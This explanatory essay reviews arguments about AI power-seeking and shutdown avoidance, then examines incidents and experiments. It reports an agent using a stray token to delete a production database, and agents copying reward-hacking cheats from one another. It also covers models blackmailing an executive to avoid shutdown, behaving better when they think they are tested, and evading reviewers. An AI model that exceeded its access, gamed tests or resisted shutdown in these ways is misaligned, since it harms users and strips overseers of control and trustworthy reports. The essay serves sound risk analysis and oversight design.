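The argument goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in 2007 and published in 2008. He argued that goal-seeking systems would protect themselves, gather resources and try to improve themselves. In improving themselves, they would clarify their goals until these amounted to a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and they would then protect that function from changes. He called these tendencies drives, by which he meant they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates several of them with chess. A system whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better, and should resist a change of goal that would make it play less chess.

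*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions and moves that its programmers defined. More computing power would let the program search that space further but would never lead it to look for strategies in the outside world. This objection is right about chess engines but much less convincing about an agent that writes and runs code, because such an agent can consider nearly anything a program can do.

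Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined instrumental convergence with the thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even if it places no value on its own survival, it is more likely to finish the count if it continues to exist and to want to count sand, so it has a reason to avoid being destroyed or having its goal changed.

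Bostrom qualifies this claim in several ways. The agent's goal has to extend some way into the future. An agent that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, and an agent may even deliberately change its own goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want. He claims only that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, which leaves open which goals developers are likely to produce.

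The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks in a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, that Bostrom urges humility about the goals of a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) but not about how it would pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone can know so much about how such a system would pursue its goals while knowing so little about what those goals are.

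### Carlsmith's forecast

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

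| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
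| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent, which was his forecast in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The first two premises have become much easier to believe now that companies sell agents that plan and act. Someone who treats both as certain and keeps the other four figures gets 9.9 per cent. Someone who also halves the figures for premises 3, 4 and 5 gets 1.2 per cent. So most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and how far any power-seeking would go.

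Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower figure. But a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. He also says that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for sharing the worry. He expects this to bias him in ways that are often hard to correct, and has tried to roughly allow for it in his figures.

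Instrumental convergence matters most for premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and has a flaw in its objectives, so that in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This is misalignment and may be very harmful, but the system doesn't hack into other computers to serve town A better or resist the people who come to disconnect it. He thinks flawed systems that plan well would usually do such things. To avoid them, a system would have to understand that power would advance its aims and plan skilfully towards those aims, yet consistently reject every plan that involved seeking power. He calls that "a delicate dance", though he accepts that training might produce it. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

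Sceptics often answer that most people are far more intelligent than other animals and have no wish to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint therefore depends partly on how hard it is for them to gain power, and a very capable agent might find it easy. But picking up a cheque harms nobody, so the example is good evidence that people like power when it comes easily, but weaker evidence that they would take it from others.

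Another common objection is that evolution made humans power-seeking and AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith finds this weak in its simple form, because the argument from usefulness doesn't depend on evolution. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train the tendency away fairly easily, since evolution never selected against it. This is partly why he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40 per cent.

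Getting power would also be much harder than seeking it. Carlsmith lists what a system would need, including money, computing power, secrecy and people or machines to do physical work, and notes that a semiconductor factory costs billions of dollars and would be hard to hide. He expects that early failures would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He thinks humanity would more likely than not keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

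### Measuring power

None of this defines power precisely. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical definition and used it to prove results about a simplified kind of agent. The agent moves between a finite number of situations, called states, and each state gives it a reward. The definition is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. The reward function R gives each state a score, so R(s) is the score for s. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. V∗(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent could collect from s onwards by always making the best choice. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because this total includes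 the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control.

E means the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. A state scores highly only if an agent could do well from it under many of these reward functions, so the formula measures power in general rather than success at one goal. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 1.

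In a simple example, an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on. Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. All four outcomes are permanent. Each has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent's choice depends only on these long-run rewards.

Once the agent is off, it gets the one reward for being off, which averages 1/2. If it stays on, it takes the best of three rewards. All three fall below a number x with probability x³, so the best of them averages 3/4. The off state therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the on state has a POWER of 3/4, whatever the value of γ. The agent should stay on unless the reward for being off is the highest of the four. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is best in three draws out of four.

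Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on drawing rewards this way. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them to the outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the three outcomes of staying on gets it in the other 18. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour staying on. The general theorem is that if one set of possibilities contains a copy of another set plus others, the larger set is best under more of the reassignments. It follows that the best policy usually avoids shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In their Pac-Man example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions would favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing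 like the game's real scoring.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents can't observe the whole situation in most real tasks, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. The state with more POWER is also not always the best choice. In one of their examples, one action has a POWER of 3/4 because it can lead to three outcomes, while another has a POWER of 2/3 because it can lead to only two. But the second action reaches its outcomes sooner, so the first is best for only a third of the reward functions.

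Training matters more than any of these limits because developers do not assign rewards at random. They try to reward what they want, so some reassignments are far more likely than others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A few changes to the off-switch example show how much depends on training.

| How the four rewards come about | Draws in which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| All independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 75% |
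| The three outcomes of staying on always share one reward | 50% |
| Being off always scores 0.9 | 27% |
| Being off scores between 0 and 0.5, because the job is left unfinished | 97% |

Training could push the result in either direction. If developers reliably teach a system to value being switched off, accepting it is the better option in most draws. If they teach it only to finish jobs, being off is nearly always worse than staying on. The figure of 27 per cent also depends on staying on having three outcomes with independent rewards. With 30 independent outcomes, at least one beats 0.9 in 96 per cent of draws. If the outcomes all share one reward, staying on is best in only 10 per cent of draws, however many outcomes there are.

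### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that discussions of the thesis fail to separate claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. A third, much stronger claim is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second with the single word "implying". According to Thorstad, only the third claim supports a conclusion like Carlsmith's, and neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

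His own case shows that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents can have several goals and need not sacrifice all the others to one. Those who predict a catastrophe have to show that an AI agent would care so little about everything else that it would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve one goal.

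The informal argument that capable systems would seek power starts from misalignment. Thorstad grants that developers will produce misaligned systems, but replies that the degree matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. To argue for extreme misalignment, Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours, because that was the fastest way to run trials. Thorstad thinks the story depends on a system that treats its instruction as a bare formula. He put the same plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds, which it explained. He also considers the known training failures too mild, and the systems too simple, to support the argument, as with a program that was rewarded for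 having few unwatered tomatoes in view and put a bucket over its head.

A chat answer is limited evidence, however. It suggests that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not that it would avoid every harmful step in a long task with tools and a deadline. Experiments on agents' behaviour can test that more directly. A system can also understand a value without having it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As it became more intelligent, it might learn exactly what people mean by "good", but it would have no reason to start trying to win. Thorstad's evidence still has some value, because the older stories were based on systems that could not grasp what their users meant, and language models plainly can.

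Thorstad's main objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it concerns shutdown, and proving that agents would avoid being switched off does not show that they would disempower humanity to prevent it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds, drawing on Gallow's work, that an agent that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs, since without them it would have fewer agents to deal with.

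Thorstad also tries to show that counting outcomes leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose an agent's developers, instead of switching it off, offer it Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that it can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If rewards are drawn independently for nine outcomes in Dreamland and three outside it, the best outcome will be in Dreamland nine times out of twelve on average. Either developers could remove the danger just by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about the same. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, in which case the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent would choose.

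Finally, he denies that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its rewards. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think it is just luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of an intelligent system that had learned its values from reasonably good training.

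A defender can accept the point about Dreamland and still keep most of the argument. The argument requires the agent to care about the differences between the outcomes, and an agent with an unfinished job does care whether it gets finished. If being off scores between 0 and 0.5, as in the last row of the table above, staying on is best in 75 per cent of draws even when there is only one way to stay on. The comparison with the old lady is also less helpful than it looks, because it assumes that training gives AI systems values about as reliably as an upbringing gives them to people, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise. Turner and colleagues concede that designers will try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

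Carlsmith also needs less than Thorstad's strongest claim. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, and his fifth that the effects add up to disempowerment. Neither requires a wide range of agents each to aim at something that would ruin humanity. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a small proportion of bad ones may be enough. Thorstad could rightly reply that "some" is still a claim about probability and that nobody has a sound way to estimate it. But his own argument doesn't support a low estimate either. He shows that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, but it could still be fairly likely.

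### Predicting agents whose goals nobody knows

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He models an agent that always chooses the option with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. He assumes almost nothing about its goals: it might prefer any outcome to any other, no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and it isn't indifferent between all of them. He treats power as the range of outcome probabilities the agent could bring about by its choices.

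From these assumptions alone, he proves that if one position gives the agent every option another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. It may even accept a risk or give something up to get there. Survival fits this pattern, at least roughly, because an agent that stays in existence can usually get the same result as one that has been destroyed by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. Information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

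But in most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally probable. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please scores one outcome 0 and the other three 1, so its expected score is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please scores one outcome 1 and the other three 0, so its expected score is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Each wants a different kind of power, so nobody can say which position most agents would choose without knowing something about their goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with unknown goals are more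 likely to do.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power is in the best possible position to achieve any goal, and an agent close to it is nearly as well placed. Tarsney concludes that the thesis would be informative about agents with a good chance of reaching or nearly reaching absolute power, unless they were already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. It would be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and trying to get more is risky.

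It is hard to settle whether capable systems would seek power by watching today's agents. If an agent does not seek power when the attempt would be difficult and likely to fail, that is weak evidence about what it would do if power were easy to gain. The thesis predicts power-seeking most strongly in that second situation, which is also the hardest to test safely. Carlsmith similarly argues that deployed systems might behave well for years because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk of detection.

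Tarsney is uncertain about the larger argument for catastrophe. He has not shown that the goals of real agents would be anything like random, and he notes that an agent might simply have an aversion to seeking power. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but are so deferential that any one of them could change the order by asking. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Still, he says concern doesn't require precise figures, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

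### If the thesis is false

The five-premise argument for checks would still hold if instrumental convergence were wrong and no AI system ever sought power for itself. It relies on errors, hostile instructions and wrong goals, and on the harm these can do when a system has greater authority. Carlsmith's grid system does not seek power, but town B still has no electricity during the storm. A coding agent can delete a live database by mistake. An agent can also end up with great power without seeking it, like the adviser whose recommendations the head of a company always accepts.

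Even if Bostrom's thesis is wrong, the risk of misuse would still support much of the case for checks that can withstand a determined opponent. A thief who took over an agent with a payment login would want it to hide what it was doing, keep its access and stay running, which is how a power-seeking agent would behave. Records that the agent cannot edit, backups that it cannot reach and limits on its spending would all be worth having against the thief.

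Other parts of the case would lose much of their support. Nobody would have reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown to serve its own purposes, so research on designs that make systems accept shutdown would be less urgent, and an ordinary off switch would be enough if someone used it in time. Good behaviour in tests would also be more reassuring, because developers would not have to suspect the agent of behaving well only until it had more freedom, though tests would still miss rare failures and new situations. Mistakes and attacks could still do enormous harm, but not by the route in Carlsmith's premises. Measures that give up large benefits to block that route, such as a ban on building highly capable agents, would need some other justification.

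The thesis also affects how good a check has to be. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 4 per cent of an agent's honest mistakes. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are small and the company can undo them. But an agent trying to get past the reviewers would look for kinds of harmful action that both miss. If it found one, it could use it every time, and the 96 per cent catch rate would be a poor measure of the company's safety.

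## What agents have done when little checked them

Reports of harm by AI agents can support different conclusions. A mistake by an agent with more authority than its task needs is a reason to limit authority, whatever one thinks of Bostrom's or Carlsmith's arguments. An agent that satisfies a faulty test instead of doing what people asked is evidence about badly specified goals. Only an agent that acts against the people in charge, for example by threatening them, directly supports the fears about power-seeking. The evidence also differs in quality. The mistakes happened at real companies, but the faulty tests were part of an experiment and the best-known threats were made in a scenario about a fictional company.

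### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and keeping track of vehicles. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the data had been recovered.

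The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held production data. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its database and the backups.

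Crane had created the token, which PocketOS left in a file, to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project, but he conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Several checks might have stopped the deletion or made it harmless. If a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, in case the person changed their mind. If a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. Railway's documentation warned that such deletions were permanent, and an employee pointed to it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread in which a customer asked for help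 after losing a volume on 13 April. People who know a system well can work with a rule like that for years without trouble, but an agent that tries things quickly and does not read the documentation is much more likely to run into it.

The harm was serious but mostly temporary. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's post as accepting some of the blame.

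Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken several of its instructions, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can explain its own behaviour plausibly while leaving out the real cause. Crane does confirm that the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's and his own project's instructions. The agent could ignore these instructions, so they were not a check in the sense used here. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limits.

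The incident was mainly an error, since the agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting. Its search for a credential that nobody had given it is harder to explain as a mistake. The agent gained more authority because that helped with its task, which is a very mild case of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But programmers also look for passwords in configuration files, and a model trained on their work could have picked up the habit without any general tendency to gain power. The agent also didn't hide the deletion or resist Crane's questions.

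The system around the model also needs examining. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system, including its people and organisations. One reason for using this method is that a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. Railway's interface obeyed any command that came with a valid token, as its designers intended. Replacing the model might have made the mistake less likely, but the next mistake with that token would have been just as destructive.

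Abdelwahab overstates the safety of Railway's newer connection for AI tools when he recommends it. He writes that it offers a fixed list of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The list prevents an agent from sending arbitrary commands, but not from using a permitted tool on the wrong project, so the delay on deletions is still needed.

### The television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported a loss that looked very similar. According to the summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had erased the whole project beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement.

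TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told the newspaper that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed the human factor. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not quite rule out AI, since a person might have made a mistake while using it. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage had survived, but the backup of the edited season had failed. Editors had to re-edit the series, and the premiere moved from November to 2027.

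Nobody outside TV4 seems to have checked its finding, but a named director and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources. The case should therefore not count as harm by an AI agent unless new evidence comes out. There was probably no agent, so its access can't be described. The missing check was a working backup, which would have saved the season whether a person or a program had deleted it.

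In this case, a person with access to the server apparently did about as much damage as the agent at PocketOS, and the outcome was worse, because TV4 had to remake the season while Railway recovered the database. Two cases can't show that agents are more dangerous than employees, because that requires comparing how often each makes such mistakes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agent at PocketOS was probably trying to do its job. Agents can also do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and controlled experiments are more informative about this than accidents. The best-known form is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Vaid committed in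 writing to the design and main comparisons of each experiment before running it.

Every agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer on the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The marks normally came from an automatic check that accepted any code passing the visible tests, so it accepted cheating code and rejected honest submissions.

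All results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model used for about four in five of the agents. They come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
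| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In other experiments, which used automatic marking, most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed it as rejected. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent.

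Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents that copied one often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives that reasoning less weight than the experiments that changed only the mark, because written reasoning can omit the causes of a model's behaviour. The second is that the record shows agents a method, since every honest program failed the faulty test and the cheat passed it. This would explain why rejecting a cheat did so little to prevent copying, as agents could still see the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

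Agents also cheated when they had no example to follow. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given it. The agents had a clear rule and a grading system that contradicted it, and many followed the grading system. Wiener worried that machines would pursue the stated aim instead of the intended one, but he assumed that people had failed to state what they wanted, whereas these instructions did state it.

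The largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. That gap alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random after the start, and some problems may invite cheating more than others. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the contents of the record are better evidence of cause.

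Cheating carried over to a new problem in some cases but not others. Some agents saw an accepted cheat, then received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

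Models also differed widely. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

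These experiments support premise 3, that no present method shows in advance that an agent is free of faults. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have found a cheating rate of 7 per cent and had no reason to expect 94. The experiments also complicate the earlier example of the overstretched reviewer, which assumed that harmful actions occur at a fixed rate. If agents copy each other, a cheat that the reviewer misses in the morning can raise the rate for the rest of the day. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when the cheat was unmarked, but 82 per cent did when the system had already accepted it, so the timing of a check may matter as much as its accuracy.

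It is unclear how often any of this happens in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem whose tests could be passed only by cheating. Real tests are sometimes wrong, but an agent can usually pass them by doing the work properly. The cheating agents also did not try to stop anyone from correcting them.

### Blackmail in an invented company

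*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, June 2025) is the most quoted evidence of agents acting against people. It tested 16 models from several developers by giving each one control of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had a harmless business goal, such as promoting American competitiveness, and could send messages without approval. It then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

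Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Lynch and colleagues varied the pressure on the models and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the company's goals and the model's could be enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

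Critics rightly objected that the scenarios were contrived. The emails put the threat and the secret close together, a deadline ruled out slow solutions, and the researchers had deliberately closed off most of the model's harmless ways to avoid being replaced. A model trained on a lot of fiction might also treat the affair as a hint about what should happen next. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 per cent figure is the rate in a situation built to bring out blackmail, so a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its own email agent is to blackmail anyone.

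When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. It doesn't show that belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, and whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely. If belief was the cause, a model that recognises safety tests will look safer than it is.

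The experiments are contrived partly on purpose, because studying what agents do when they gain by harming people requires somebody to build such a situation. That is a good reason to run them, but the results show only that models of 2025 could choose to harm a person when harm was the easiest way to keep running or to protect a goal, not that they had a general aim to gain power.

Later work suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is impressive because advising a person is quite different from acting as an agent under pressure. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training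 on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. So a developer can get an excellent score without making the model much safer. This is especially a problem for well-known tests like the blackmail scenario, since a model that does well on them may have learned to handle only that sort of story.

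Carlsmith's third premise is that it is much harder to build capable systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do. The positive results make this premise somewhat less likely than the 2025 experiments alone would suggest. Checks are still needed, because a clean test result cannot rule out rare failures.

### From incidents to rates

Accidents happen in real situations, whereas researchers choose the situations in experiments. But an experiment records how many agents behaved well, while after an accident nobody knows how many similar agents did the same kind of work that day without trouble. A list of 100 deleted databases could mean a rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, depending on whether agents worked with live databases a million times that year or a billion. Waymo counts the miles its cars drive without incident, but no such count exists for coding agents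 with database passwords.

The lists also miss some accidents and exaggerate others. Crane published his story while his customers were in trouble and he was angry with two suppliers, but a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. By contrast, *Aftonbladet*'s story had spread abroad within hours, before TV4's investigation. Even a true report can go out of date. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes "significant data loss". A count of losses based on such summaries would include data that Railway later recovered.

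Incident reports are much better at showing how an accident can happen. One case is enough to show that a forgotten token can lead to the loss of a live database, and which change would have prevented it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". The PocketOS incident fits that description, because a delay on deletions was already available on Railway's own website and a token with narrower permissions would have made the command fail.

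Whether such cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. Barrett and colleagues use an engineering definition, under which a system loses control whenever it leaves the limits that keep it safe. The PocketOS case meets that definition. They also quote a stricter one from the International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The PocketOS case falls far short of this because the agent answered Crane's questions, and Railway recovered the data and changed its rules.

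The Singapore Consensus treats behaviour that undermines control, such as hiding abilities during a test, as an early warning of loss of control, but such behaviour does not show that current systems could cause it. A model that can recognise a test, deceive a supervisor or find a stray password has some of the abilities it would need to escape control permanently. It would also have to combine them reliably over a long period, find computers to run on, and withstand people trying to stop it. None of the cases at PocketOS, in Vaid's networks or in the invented company tested all of that together. In 2026 some models did act outside their test environments, which is more worrying than cheating on a faulty test but is still only one of the steps.

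## Human oversight and when it works

Human oversight means that people watch what an AI system does and have the knowledge and the means to intervene. They can approve each action before the system takes it, supervise the system while it works and step in when something looks wrong, or review what it did after it finishes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses a similar division into steering, real-time monitoring and auditing afterwards.

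The best form of oversight for a task depends mostly on how quickly a bad action causes harm and whether anyone can undo it. Requiring approval makes the agent wait, so it works however fast the agent is, as long as the task can be delayed. A system that makes payments can wait an hour for a signature, but one that brakes a car has no time to wait for approval. Approval also takes someone's attention at every step, so it makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

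Supervision takes less attention, but it works only if the supervisor has time to notice the harm and react, and if the agent stops when told to. A person can stop an agent that drifts off its task over an afternoon, but could not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Review afterwards takes the least work of the three because the reviewer can read a sample. It may keep a fault from happening again, but it cannot prevent the first instance.

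| | Someone can undo the result | Nobody can undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm develops slowly | Review afterwards, such as for edits to a shared document | Supervision, with approval of the decisive steps, such as for a long chemical procedure |
| Harm follows at once | Review afterwards plus a tested backup, such as for bulk changes to customer records | Approval if the action can wait, such as for sending a confidential file; otherwise limits set in advance, such as for a car |

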